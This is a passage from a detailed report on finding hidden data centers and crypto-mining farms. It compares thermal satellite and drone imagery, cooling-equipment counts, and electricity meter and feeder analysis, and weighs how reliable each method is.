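The best-known thermal image of a mining farm shows one of the world's largest, a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) released the image, which has a resolution of 3.5 m, on 16 December 2025. The company pointed out distinct warm areas at the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and wrote that these showed which parts of the site were running and which were dormant.

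An ordinary satellite photograph shows that a hall or transformer exists, while a thermal image can show whether it is warm. This would improve an estimate of the load at a half-built or half-empty site. However, the release gives no temperatures or estimate in megawatts. It also does not compare the warm areas with meter readings or the owner's records, so an outsider cannot check how well they matched the equipment in use.

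SatVu did not name the mine either. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, a Space.com report, notes that Riot Platforms has a mine in Rockdale and gives its consumption as 700 MW. The report adds that HotSat-1 most likely took the image in 2023, before the satellite failed. SatVu had described the image as showing "near-real-time activity". Because SatVu knew where the mine was, the image is evidence that a thermal camera can inspect a very large site, with about 70 times the load of the 10 MW example, but not that anyone could find a small one.

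SatVu has since published more impressive cases, though they involve things hotter than computers. According to ADS's *SatVu releases first light imagery from HotSat-2* (2026), a company release posted by the trade body, HotSat-2 photographed a Cuban refinery on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. Payload (2026) reports that a night image of a gas plant in Australia showed it was producing around the clock. SatVu says it can detect when a data center starts operating in the same way, often days or weeks before the owner announces it, but the company has not published a set of start dates against which to test this claim.

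The Atlanta image is independent of any satellite company but much coarser. For a HAQAST poster, Friedland and Holloway examined the QTS Atlanta 1 data center using Landsat 8 data from January to June 2022, and the building appeared warmer than the structures around it. They describe the work as exploratory and leave changes over time to future research. They did not compare the data center with a large building without servers. Landsat normally passes in mid-morning, when the sun is already heating roofs, so some or all of the difference could come from the roof's size and material.

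### Do data centers warm the land around them?

If server heat warmed the ground for kilometres around, even a satellite with coarse resolution could find data centers. In *The data heat island effect*, a widely reported paper from March 2026, Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues seemed to show such warming. They used 20 years of surface temperatures on a 500 m grid from MODIS, a NASA satellite instrument. They started with a database of more than 11,000 data centers, excluded those in dense cities, and removed faulty data and outliers, which left 6,733 records.

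After removing the seasonal cycle, researchers compared each site's average temperature for a month with its average over the preceding months, usually covering five years. Around the month when a data center started operating, the temperature rose by 2.07 °C on average, ranging from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. They found a rise of 1 °C as far as 4.5 km away and slight warming at 10 km. They called this a "data heat island" and linked it to heat from the computers.

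The size of the effect is hard to reconcile with the heat available. By the pixel calculation above, the warm roof of a 10 MW site would raise the temperature of a 500 m pixel by less than a tenth of a degree. Masley calculates that a 100 MW data center would supply only 12.5 watts per square metre to a circle of 1.6 km radius, even if all its heat went into the soil. Keeping that ground 1.5 °C warmer, as the paper's results would require, takes at least 15 watts per square metre. In practice most of the heat rises and blows away, and Masley estimates the actual warming at 0.02 to 0.05 °C.

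Most of the sites were also much smaller than 100 MW. In *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, an analysis for the data-center industry body Uptime Institute, Judge (2026) puts them at around 10 to 20 MW and notes that operators switch on such sites gradually.

Both critics have a simpler explanation: buildings and paving are hotter than the grass they replace. If new roofs and car parks are 20 °C warmer than grass, 25,000 square metres of them will raise the average temperature of a 500 m pixel by 2 °C, even with every server switched off. New roads, warehouses and housing in the same district could account for warming further out. Uptime Institute has an interest in the matter, but that does not affect the arithmetic. The paper has no control group of new warehouses or shopping centres, which would have been the obvious way to separate the effect of the buildings from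 that of the computers.

A large construction project can raise surface temperature even without a server hall. Beijing Daxing International Airport offers a rough comparison. *Is Green Enough?* (2025) examined satellite data from 2014 to 2019, which cover the airport's construction, and found a marked rise in surface temperature, strongest in the central built-up zone. The study attributes the rise mainly to sealed ground, denser building and the loss of plants, which cool the land by evaporating water.

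Marinoni and colleagues found that the temperature jumps in the month when operations begin, which remains unexplained. The roof and car park should already have been warming the pixel by then, and a gradual increase in computing load would not produce a sudden jump either. Masley first suggested that builders add the roof and car park last, but withdrew the idea after people with construction experience disagreed. The start dates in the database may be inaccurate, but nobody has shown this.

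For the Arizona study, David Sailor's team measured the waste heat directly from June to October 2025 by driving cars with fast temperature sensors upwind and downwind of four data centers of 36 to 169 MW. Air on the downwind side was 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer on average and at most 2.2 °C warmer, and the effect was detectable about 500 m from the edge of the site. A person with a good thermometer could detect this warming downwind of a large site, but in a 500 m satellite pixel it would be indistinguishable from the temperature differences between roofs.

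### Night images, repeats and steady heat

Most of the false warmth comes from the sun, so the simplest improvement is to take thermal images at night. After sunset, a thin roof over an unheated warehouse soon cools to the air temperature or a little below, while equipment heated by a 10 MW load stays warm. Concrete and asphalt release stored heat for hours, so just before dawn is a better time than midnight.

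Repeated images let an analyst compare a place with its own past, which removes any error that stays the same, such as a wrong emissivity for the roof. If a warehouse has stood for five years and its vents become 10 °C warmer one spring, the building itself cannot be the cause. Marinoni and colleagues also compared each site with its past, but their comparison began before the building existed.

Averaging many images also reduces random errors from wind, humidity and thin cloud, which shrink with the square root of the number of images. If the difference between a pixel and its neighbours varies by 1 °C from night to night, an average over 25 nights has an uncertainty of about 0.2 °C. The 0.4 °C rise that a 1 MW site causes in an ECOSTRESS pixel would then be twice the error. Collecting 25 clear night images would take a little over a year if the instrument passes every four days, half the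 passes come at night and half of those are clear. The result would be useful only for testing a suspected address, because in a search of a million pixels, chance alone would push more than 20,000 past the same threshold.

The timing of the heat is another clue, because equipment under a constant load gives off heat at a constant rate, while the heat from offices and most workshops follows working hours. The site's surface temperature still changes with the weather, so it needs to be compared with that of similar buildings nearby. The temperature difference should stay nearly constant, after allowing for sun and wind, if it comes from equipment under a constant load, whereas the difference caused by a sun-warmed roof is large by day and shrinks at night. ECOSTRESS suits this comparison because it passes over at varying hours, but its pixels are too coarse for all but large sites.

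A steady excess of heat, like a steady electrical load, could also come from a cold store or a telephone exchange. A site that releases its heat into a river or the sea, as an underwater data center does, may produce little rooftop heat.

### What drones add

A drone flies below the clouds and much closer to the roof than a satellite. A common thermal camera for drones has 640 by 512 pixels and resolves about 10 cm from a height of 100 m. The exhaust opening of a single mining machine would cover several of these pixels, so an operator could distinguish a row of hot vents from a warm wall. Satellites look mostly down, but a drone can also view a building from the side, where many small sites have their fans and windows. The operator can fly in a calm hour before dawn and repeat the flight the next night.

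Thermal cameras on drones typically detect temperature differences of less than 0.1 °C, though their absolute readings may be wrong by 2 °C or more. This error matters little in a search, because a vent 10 °C warmer than the wall beside it still stands out. Even a 100 kW mining farm gives off as much heat as about 50 electric kettles boiling continuously.

The main drawback of drones is that they cover little ground. At 10 metres per second, a drone that records a strip 60 m wide surveys about one square kilometre in half an hour, or less if the strips overlap enough to make a map, and most small drones then need a new battery. A city of 500 square kilometres would take at least 500 such flights, so drones are useful mainly after a tip or an electricity record has narrowed the search to a few streets. Power companies use them this way, and a thermal drone led to the discovery of a mining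 farm in the Mexican state of Puebla.

A drone also needs a pilot within a few kilometres, permission to fly, and a low risk of being shot down. A thermal search may need legal authority as well. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the US Supreme Court ruled that federal agents had carried out a search requiring a warrant when they scanned a suspect's home with a thermal imager during a marijuana investigation, because the device was not in general public use and revealed information about the inside of the home (SlashGear, *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns*). Indoor cannabis growers and miners both run equipment that uses a lot of power for long hours and have to get rid of the heat, so police looking for one may find the other.

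## Cooling equipment, generators and substations in daylight images

Daylight satellite images show a server hall's cooling equipment, though not the heat it removes. The equipment stands outdoors, and a site that uses more power needs more of it, so an analyst can count the units to estimate how much power the site can handle. Epoch AI has used such images to help catalogue 99 large AI data centers, but it already knew roughly where most of them were. The images are far better for measuring known sites than for finding unknown ones.

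### Why cooling is the most useful sign

Without its cooling equipment, a server hall is a large box with a flat, pale roof, much like a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and a substation, where transformers lower the incoming voltage. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centers may be hard to tell from other industrial buildings in satellite images, and suggest that cooling may be the key difference.

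An owner who accepts some interruptions can leave out the generators, and a substation may serve a whole district. Cooling is harder to omit because almost all the power a site draws becomes heat that must be removed. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI says the team focuses on cooling because it is a good guide to power use, which can then be used to estimate computing capacity and cost.

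Cooling equipment alone is weak evidence, since most big buildings have some. Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *Using AI to Measure Cooling Demand from Aerial Imagery* describes software that finds cooling units in aerial photographs, counts their fans and calculates their capacity. For Manhattan, a borough full of offices, shops and flats, it calculated about 10.6 GW, with the highest values in Midtown and the Financial District. That is two-thirds of the combined IT power of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's catalogue. An analyst therefore has to look for buildings with more cooling than their size and apparent purpose require, such as a two-storey shed with as many fans as a skyscraper.

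### Towers, chillers and dry coolers

The three most important kinds of outdoor cooling equipment are cooling towers, air-cooled chillers and dry coolers. In a cooling tower, warm water from the building trickles down through a box while a fan pulls air up through it. Some of the water evaporates, which carries away most of the heat. An air-cooled chiller works like a large household air conditioner. A compressor moves heat from the building's water into coils, and fans blow air over them. A dry cooler passes warm liquid through finned pipes and blows air across them, like a car radiator, without using evaporation or a compressor.

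The table describes how cooling and power equipment looks from above. It draws mainly on the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst who had also contributed to Epoch AI's catalogue.

| Equipment | Appearance from above | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling tower | Rectangular blocks in a row or cluster, with large round fans | Dry cooler |
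| Air-cooled chiller | Container-like box with a grid of many small fans | Ordinary air conditioner |
| Dry cooler | Long bank of fans above finned pipes | Cooling tower |
| Backup generator | Thin boxes in an even row beside the hall, without fans | Storage container |
| Gas turbine | Larger unit with a round exhaust stack and a square air filter | Backup generator |
| Substation | Grey lot with transformers, steel frames and cables | A neighbour's substation |

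Most of these features show up in images with 50 cm pixels, but the small fans on a chiller need pixels of 30 cm or less. Such images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Even at the lowest price, photographing the whole of Iran once would cost about $25 million. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free and frequent images with 10 m pixels, which are detailed enough for an analyst to follow land clearing and new roofs but not to count fans.

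Health inspectors also need to recognise cooling towers, because the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease can grow in them. According to *Strategies for Identifying Cooling Towers*, from the US public health agency CDC, tower fans tend to be larger than air conditioner fans, with wider gaps between the blades. Fans on the side of a tower are difficult or impossible to see from directly above, so the agency recommends tilted aerial photographs or street-level views. The California Department of Public Health calls separating towers from air conditioners and other machines with fans one of the most difficult parts of the search. These inspectors search ordinary towns where nobody is hiding anything, and they can visit a building to check.

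### Generators, substations and mining farms

Backup generators usually run on diesel and start when the main supply fails. They help identify a site, and in the United States their exhaust normally requires an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the power of each one. Owners have often installed enough generators to carry the whole site at peak load, but Epoch AI warns that this is becoming less common at the largest AI sites. For example, Microsoft explains in *Infinite scale* (2025) that the local grid at its Fairwater site near Atlanta is reliable enough to do without on-site generation for the AI chips. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* gives the site's IT power as 636 MW. The absence of a row of generators is therefore only weak evidence that a site is not a data center, even a very large one.

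American substations mostly stand in the open, while in China a plain rectangular building often covers the equipment, and only the cables outside identify it as a substation. The Federation of American Scientists also found indoor substations in the United Arab Emirates, where the buildings protect the equipment from the heat. A large building with nothing but trucks and loading bays around its edges is more likely to be a warehouse than a data center.

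A mining farm can have fewer of these features. Meier and colleagues reported that most miners buy no backup generators, and a simple farm cools its machines by drawing outside air through them, without chillers or towers. Images still show long sheds or containers, with a power line and transformers that look too big for them. *Forbes* found this combination when it looked for undisclosed, state-owned Bitcoin mines in Bhutan. Business Insider reports that the images showed long rectangular units and cooling systems among forested mountains, with high-capacity lines and transformers connecting the sites to hydroelectric plants.

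A photograph of containers and transformers could show either a cryptocurrency mine or a data center, and the presence or absence of chillers is not conclusive either. The very large mine at Rockdale, Texas, has rooftop chillers. SynMax, which sells monitoring of such sites, reports in its post *Muskogee's first data hall is already live at least two weeks ahead* (2026) that the first hall of a new data center in Muskogee, Oklahoma, consists of rows of containers beside large banks of heat exchangers.

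Separating AI from other computing is even harder, and Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to do it. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI tries to do so at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, and judges that the west and south zones have enough cooling for AI work and the north zone does not. This is a reasonable inference at a campus known to belong to a maker of AI chips. At an unknown site, dense cooling would show only that the equipment uses a lot of power in a small space, which is also true of mining machines.

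### From fans to megawatts

In Epoch AI's method, an analyst first identifies the type of cooling equipment, because each type has its own formula. The analyst then counts the units and the fans on each one, and may also measure the fans' diameter and the unit's floor space. A statistical model, fitted to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products, estimates each unit's cooling capacity from these features. For air-cooled chillers, the main input is the number of fans. *Estimating cooling capacities from aerial images using convolutional neural networks* (2023) had earlier applied a similar approach to chillers in cities.

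Two formulas turn the result into electrical power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is a number slightly above 1, because the cooling plant also removes heat from power supplies and lamps, so its capacity must exceed the IT power. Peak PUE is the PUE at maximum load. Epoch AI usually assumes it is 1.2 for a big cloud company such as Google.

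One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. According to a permit, the towers can handle 144,480 US gallons of water a minute, roughly nine tonnes a second. By an industry convention, 3 gallons a minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 W. (This is more than the 3,517 W in a ton of refrigeration because the tower must also remove the heat that a chiller's compressor adds.) The permit's figure therefore implies a capacity of 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, within 1% of the model's estimate.

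The two numbers agree closely, but both are nominal. The permit gives a flow of water, and the heat removed also depends on how much the water cools in the tower. The convention assumes a drop of 10 °F (5.6 °C). If the real drop were 7 °F, the same flow would remove 30% less heat.

With a cooling overhead of 1.1, the formulas would give the building about 191 MW of IT power and about 230 MW in total. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the catalogue entry for the site, lists only 79 MW of IT power for each of the three buildings now running and does not explain the difference. Spare towers, or a plant sized for future chips, might explain part of it. The Omaha case is good evidence that an analyst can work out a tower's rated capacity from a photograph, but much weaker evidence that the rated capacity indicates how much power the computers use.

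According to manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the figure from Epoch AI's model, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. In practice the errors have been smaller. In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Where it had some other reference, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's results were 77 to 118% of the reference value. But Epoch AI had also used these references to tune the model, so the agreement would probably be worse at a new site. Epoch AI's further analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is about 71 to 140 MW.

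These are all estimates of capacity, and the load is usually lower. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

Where possible, Epoch AI compares its cooling estimate with other evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where each chiller has 24 fans, it had six estimates of the total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. These came from direct reports and from the cooling and chip models. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. An analyst studying a hidden site would have far fewer figures to compare.

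### The Fairwater and Amazon failures

The error range is valid only if the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook rows of large fans for evaporative cooling towers. Its model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI later learned that the fans were cooling with air alone.

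Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes the cooling system as a closed loop with no evaporation. Pipes carry hot water from the servers to "fins" on both sides of the building, where 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 m) across, cool it before it returns. Glenn Lockwood, a computing specialist, identifies the fins as dry coolers, while Epoch AI calls them air-cooled condensers. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building's IT power at 369 MW, roughly a quarter of the first result. The new figure is based partly on company statements and official filings.

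Such a large error could happen because both cooling systems look like rows of large round fans from above, but their fans handle very different amounts of heat. At 369 MW, each Fairwater fan serves about 2 MW of computing. Each fan on the Omaha towers is slightly smaller but handles about 15 MW of heat, because evaporating water removes far more heat than blowing air over dry pipes. Epoch AI caught the mistake because the answer was absurd, but the same kind of error at a 10 MW site might give a plausible answer.

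Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. The cooling system is hard to analyse from directly above, and Epoch AI's model does not cover it. An analyst who searched only for rooftop chillers and towers would therefore miss some large AI sites, although Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as newer hardware packs more power into each rack. The CDC tells its inspectors to investigate further when a building has no visible cooling at all.

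### Signs that a site is running

A finished building may stand empty for months before its computers arrive. Turning fans are one sign that it is operating. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving fan blade appears in a different place in each colour, which leaves coloured smears on the fan in the combined image.

Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats coloured smears on many fans, together with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings are running, and on this basis estimates the site's IT power at 133 MW. A few turning fans may only mean that the cooling equipment is being tested, which builders have to do before they can trust it with expensive servers. In Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville*, a few fans on the first building also show the smears, but construction equipment is still present and the estimate remains at 0 MW.

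Epoch AI also used water vapour to judge which buildings at Horinger were running. An image from March 2026 showed condensed vapour above some of the first building's towers but none above the towers of another building, which still had a crane over it. By May, that building had turning fans and cars parked in front, and Epoch AI counted it as running. Missing vapour is weaker evidence than visible vapour because moist air condenses much less readily on a warm, dry day.

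Parked cars are the weakest of these signs. The Federation of American Scientists gives them little weight by themselves because they show only that people are on site. Construction workers also park there, and a finished data center needs few staff.

Sometimes the images show no direct sign of operation, so Epoch AI has to assume a delay after construction. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* dates the start of each running building at a campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, to three months after its structure was complete. For the first building in Omaha, the researchers allowed six months after the roof was complete. At Fairwater in Wisconsin, the cooling equipment and generators already looked complete in September 2025, but Epoch AI dates the start of operation to 16 April 2026, based on a Microsoft post. A thermal image can reduce this uncertainty, as in Muskogee, where one from SynMax's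 drone showed that the heat exchangers were warm along their whole length.

### Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists examined two sites with known addresses to see what images could add to the owners' statements. The first was a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, which Khazna planned as 20 halls of 5 MW each. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before supported this, showing the outline of the site and a dark line that later proved to be a road.

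The images give less support to Khazna's next claim, made on 21 April 2025, that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. That image is 18 days older than the statement, and "steel structures" could have several meanings, but in August the eastern end of the building still had bare foundations and no steel frame. Khazna first promised to open in the third quarter of 2025 and later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

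An earlier image, from May 2024, is more relevant to finding hidden sites. Five months before the announcement, the Ajman site held some white storage units and two fenced construction yards, with a housing development going up nearby. An analyst could not have told from the image that a 100 MW data center was coming.

Colossus, the Memphis data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built for about 200,000 AI chips, has three substations. The local utility had published a satellite image with two of them marked as 8 MW and 150 MW. The third looked about as large as the 150 MW one, so the Federation of American Scientists estimated that it had the same capacity. This matched the utility's plans to supply another 150 MW. The estimate worked well, but it depended on a published figure for a similar substation next door.

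Colossus uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Estimates of its capacity using Epoch AI's method range from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. That is a wide range for one of the best-documented AI sites in the world.

The most consequential finding in Memphis came from counting gas turbines at a site whose location was already public. According to the Federation, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken from a hired aircraft in April 2025 showed 35, a breach that the company's paperwork did not reveal. A good satellite image would also have been enough for the count. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12.

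### Confirming is easier than discovering

The Federation of American Scientists concludes that daylight images are well suited to tracking construction but not to identifying data centers from scratch. Epoch AI's experience mostly supports this. It learns of sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts, and often uses permits to find the exact address. Its older database of AI computing clusters already listed Abilene, and the data company Aterio had reported Goodnight, another Texas site.

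Images are more useful when the location is known only approximately. After *The New York Times* reported Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of a large part of Madison County. They noticed a big patch of freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. The researchers found the site from images, but the newspaper had narrowed the search to one county and one company, and Amazon had used a familiar design. While searching for Meta's site in New Albany, they also found neighbouring data centers that were new to the catalogue, in a business park they were already examining.

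The mines in Bhutan are closer to being hidden sites, because their state owner had never disclosed them. But *Forbes* had satellite images and also help from people who knew about the country's cryptocurrency investments.

Epoch AI's catalogue has grown quickly. At its launch in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By 16 September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44% across 86 sites, and by 3 December it had reached the 46% mentioned earlier. That figure has a wide uncertainty range because Epoch AI must also estimate the global total, which it does from chip sales.

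The 46% is not a detection rate, because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Much of the missing capacity is therefore at sites it has not tried to find. Coverage also depends on how openly a country publishes permits and company plans. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which reuses the data, counts only three Chinese sites among the 86 in the September version. Even 100% coverage would not show that the method can find a concealed site, since the owners of nearly all the sites in the catalogue announced them or applied for permits.

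Smaller sites are the hardest to identify. The Federation of American Scientists' guidance mainly covers data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and show none of the usual features. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss many data centers below 100 MW, which could together hold a significant amount of computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore treats satellite images as most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. It adds suppliers' records as another source, since a data center needs many specialised parts besides its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining images with power measurements, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still draw far more electricity than its apparent business needs.

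## What electricity meters and feeders reveal

A data center or mining farm may look like an ordinary warehouse from above and still be the largest electricity consumer in its district. The local utility is better placed than any satellite to notice, because it measures power at several points between the substation and the customer. If power passes one meter and does not reach the next, something in between is using it. Utilities can use this method to find sites far too small for a satellite to detect, but only if they have enough meters, keep good records and employ honest staff.

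### Balancing a feeder

A feeder is a medium-voltage line that carries power from a substation to a neighbourhood or group of customers. A meter at the substation records the energy going in, and the customers' meters record the energy that the utility can bill. The two totals never match, because wires and transformers turn some of the electricity into heat. Engineers call this heat the technical loss, and estimate it from the current and the length and thickness of the lines. The rest of the gap is the non-technical loss, meaning electricity that the utility delivered but did not bill because of theft, bypassed meters or faulty records:

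Non-technical loss = energy sent − energy billed − technical loss

Suppose that over a month a substation sends an average of 5 MW into a feeder, the utility bills for 3.8 MW, and engineers estimate the technical loss at 0.3 MW. That leaves 0.9 MW unexplained. A single mining farm using all of it would have about 260 machines drawing 3.5 kW each.

The 0.9 MW is an uncertain estimate. Heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, so a hidden load also increases the technical loss. An engineer who calculated that loss from the billed 3.8 MW alone would get about 0.2 MW instead of 0.3, and would overestimate the hidden load by 0.1 MW. Billing adds errors too, especially where staff read different customers' meters on different days of the month. A 2% error in the billed total is 76 kW, enough to run more than 20 mining machines.

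Some of the gap is also likely to be ordinary theft and bad bookkeeping. The reference site Encyclopedia.pub puts these non-technical losses, after utilities have installed meters, at roughly 4–5% in developed countries and 8–11% in developing ones. On a 5 MW feeder, 8–11% is 0.4 to 0.55 MW, so in a poorer country about half of the 0.9 MW gap might exist without any mining. A sudden rise from 0.45 to 0.9 MW would be much better evidence of mining than the 0.9 MW alone.

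If the meters record hourly, the utility can also see how the gap changes over the day. Homes that steal electricity tend to use most of it in the evening, so the gap they cause shrinks overnight. A mining farm adds as much at 4 a.m. as at 8 p.m. A gap that stays close to 0.9 MW all night suggests equipment that runs constantly, which could be a mining farm but could also be an unbilled pump or cold store.

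A miner who pays for electricity through a working meter does not create a gap between what the feeder supplies and what its meters record, so the utility can find that miner only by examining the customer's own readings.

### From the feeder to the building

One feeder may serve thousands of customers through dozens of small transformers, which lower the voltage for a street or a large building. The utility can narrow the search by repeating the same subtraction at each transformer. *A Survey of Different Methods for Miner Detection* (Shakoor, 2024) describes doing this with a reference meter on the line that serves a group of neighbours. The reference meter and the customers' smart meters store readings at the same times, for instance every hour. If the reference reading exceeds the customers' total by more than a set limit, somebody in that group has an unmetered connection.

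For example, a transformer might deliver 200 kW while its customers' meters add up to 135 kW. After allowing 5 kW for losses, about 60 kW is missing, enough for 17 machines. On the feeder as a whole, 60 kW would be too small to distinguish from the errors. The drawback, as Shakoor points out, is that every customer in the group needs a smart meter and all the clocks must agree. *Smart Metering Systems Optimization for Non-Technical Losses Reduction* goes further and proposes placing meters at every node of the network, because a distributor otherwise has to record energy missed by a tampered meter as its own loss.

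Neighbours' complaints can provide another clue, because a heavy load lowers the voltage for everyone further along the same line. A 50 kW load on an ordinary three-phase supply draws about 72 amperes. Over 300 metres of a common aluminium cable, that current lowers the voltage by about 14 volts, or 6% of a 230-volt supply, which dims lamps and strains motors. Voltage in a residential street usually sags in the evening and recovers after people go to bed, so complaints about low voltage at 3 a.m. are worth investigating on site. An overloaded transformer may also fail repeatedly. Old or undersized lines cause the same complaints, however, so the utility still needs to take measurements.

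An inspector who has found the right street can clamp a current sensor around the cable entering a building and compare the result with the customer's meter. A large mismatch means the meter isn't recording all the electricity the building draws, but the inspector has to look inside to learn whether the load is a mining farm, an unlicensed ice factory or a row of workshops.

### When a flat load is suspicious

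An ordinary home might use 12 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of half a kilowatt, with peaks of several kilowatts when somebody cooks or runs a washing machine. Ten mining machines use 840 kilowatt-hours a day, so the total alone reveals them if their power passes through the meter. One machine is harder to recognise because its 84 kilowatt-hours a day could belong to a large house with electric heating. Hourly readings help distinguish the two, because demand in the house with the machine never drops below 3.5 kW, even when the occupants are asleep or away.

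Engineers measure this steadiness with the load factor, the average load divided by the peak load. If the home above has a peak of 5 kW, its load factor is about 0.1, while a mining farm's is close to 1. Cold stores, telephone exchanges and continuous factories also have high load factors because they cannot shut down each evening.

A flat load is suspicious only when it does not fit the customer's registered business. It is expected in a cold store but odd in a house, a closed shop or an empty warehouse. Small variations might distinguish a cold store from a mining farm, because refrigeration uses more power on hot afternoons and after a delivery of warm goods, while mining machines draw nearly the same power in any weather. But a mining farm's fans or air conditioners may also use more power in the heat. An interruption can be more informative than months of steady use, as when Iran's electricity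 demand fell during an internet shutdown.

Some meters measure power factor as well as power. Power factor is the ratio of the power a device uses to the product of its voltage and current. Electric motors have a lower power factor than modern computer power supplies, so in principle it helps to tell a pump from a mining machine. But Shakoor reports that methods relying on such readings have a high rate of false alarms because water pumps and even electric heaters can resemble miners.

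Harmonics, which are distortions of the current at multiples of the grid frequency, are also hard to attribute to a data center or mining farm, because other heavy equipment produces similar distortions and those from many customers blend together on a shared line.

### How well software finds miners in meter data

A utility with a million smart meters needs software to choose which customers to inspect. The most direct published test is *Illegal Miner Detection based on Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Simorgh, Khandani and Amiri, 2025), which used real readings taken every 15 minutes from 58 customers in Iran's Markazi Province. The distribution company supplied the readings and had labelled 41 of the customers as miners. The readings included active power, reactive power (which flows back and forth without doing work), and power factor on each of the three phases.

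The researchers added features from dynamic mode decomposition, a technique that breaks a series of readings into patterns, each with its own frequency and rate of growth or decay. They then used software to sort the customers into two groups without labels showing which were miners. The best version classified 74% of customers correctly, up from 62% without the added features. Software trained on the labels reached 85%, up from 79%.

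The 74% accuracy is only slightly better than the 71% a program would have scored by calling every customer a miner, since 41 of the 58 were. The difference is about two customers, which could easily be chance. The added features also made the software flag more honest customers. The 85% result is more encouraging, but it also comes from a small sample of mostly miners, whereas hardly any customers in a real city are miners.

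An earlier study of data from the same company, *Illegal Miner Detection based on Pattern Mining* (Amiri and Askari, 2022), used software to find combinations of readings that often occur together, then built a decision tree from the combinations that best separated miners from other customers. The method was more accurate than the systems the company normally used. But according to the paper, Iranian distribution companies find many normal customers who behave much like miners, which agrees with Shakoor's account of the false alarms.

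Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Combined Data-Driven Approach for Electricity Theft Detection*, combined two methods for detecting electricity theft in general and tried them on Irish smart meter data. One method looks for customers whose daily pattern of use is unusual among thousands of others. The other checks whether the unexplained loss in an area rises and falls with a particular customer's recorded use, as it would if that customer's meter missed a fixed share of the electricity. This second method can expose a thief whose readings look normal. It is less promising for a mining farm that bypasses its meter and causes a constant loss, because that loss does not vary with anyone's readings.

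*EnThM* (2026) takes a simpler approach, comparing readings taken every 15 to 30 minutes with a running average of the customer's past use. Like any comparison with the past, this works best if the early readings reflect normal use, so a customer who was already mining when the smart meter was installed may show no change.

Published accuracy figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. The survey *Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection and Prevention System for IIoT Smart Metering Networks* (2025) lists a 2016 method that detected 94% of malicious consumption patterns in data from the Irish trial. Judging that method also requires knowing the share of honest customers it flagged, since a program that flagged everybody would detect 100% of malicious patterns.

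www1.ru's *Russian Miners Face Hard Times* (2025) describes a smart meter from South Ural State University that compares a home's electricity use with a forecast based on altitude, weather, appliances and the family's circumstances. The university tested the method with data on residential buildings in nine cities of the Chelyabinsk region. The claimed 98% appears to describe the accuracy of the forecast, not the share of miners caught. The university is looking for loads of up to 200 kW on household contracts, which a much less accurate forecast would be enough to detect.

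| Method | Data | Reported result | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simorgh and colleagues, without labels | 58 Iranian customers, 41 of them miners | 74% | Customers classified correctly |
| Simorgh and colleagues, with labels | Same customers | 85% | Customers classified correctly |
| 2016 method in the survey | Irish smart meter trial | 94% | Malicious patterns detected |
| South Ural State University | Homes in nine Russian cities | 98% | Apparently, accuracy of the forecast |

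None of these results shows how many of a city's hidden miners a utility would find, or how many innocent customers it would have to visit. The software can put customers in a sensible order for inspection, but the utility still has to inspect them.

### Malaysia: thousands of small farms

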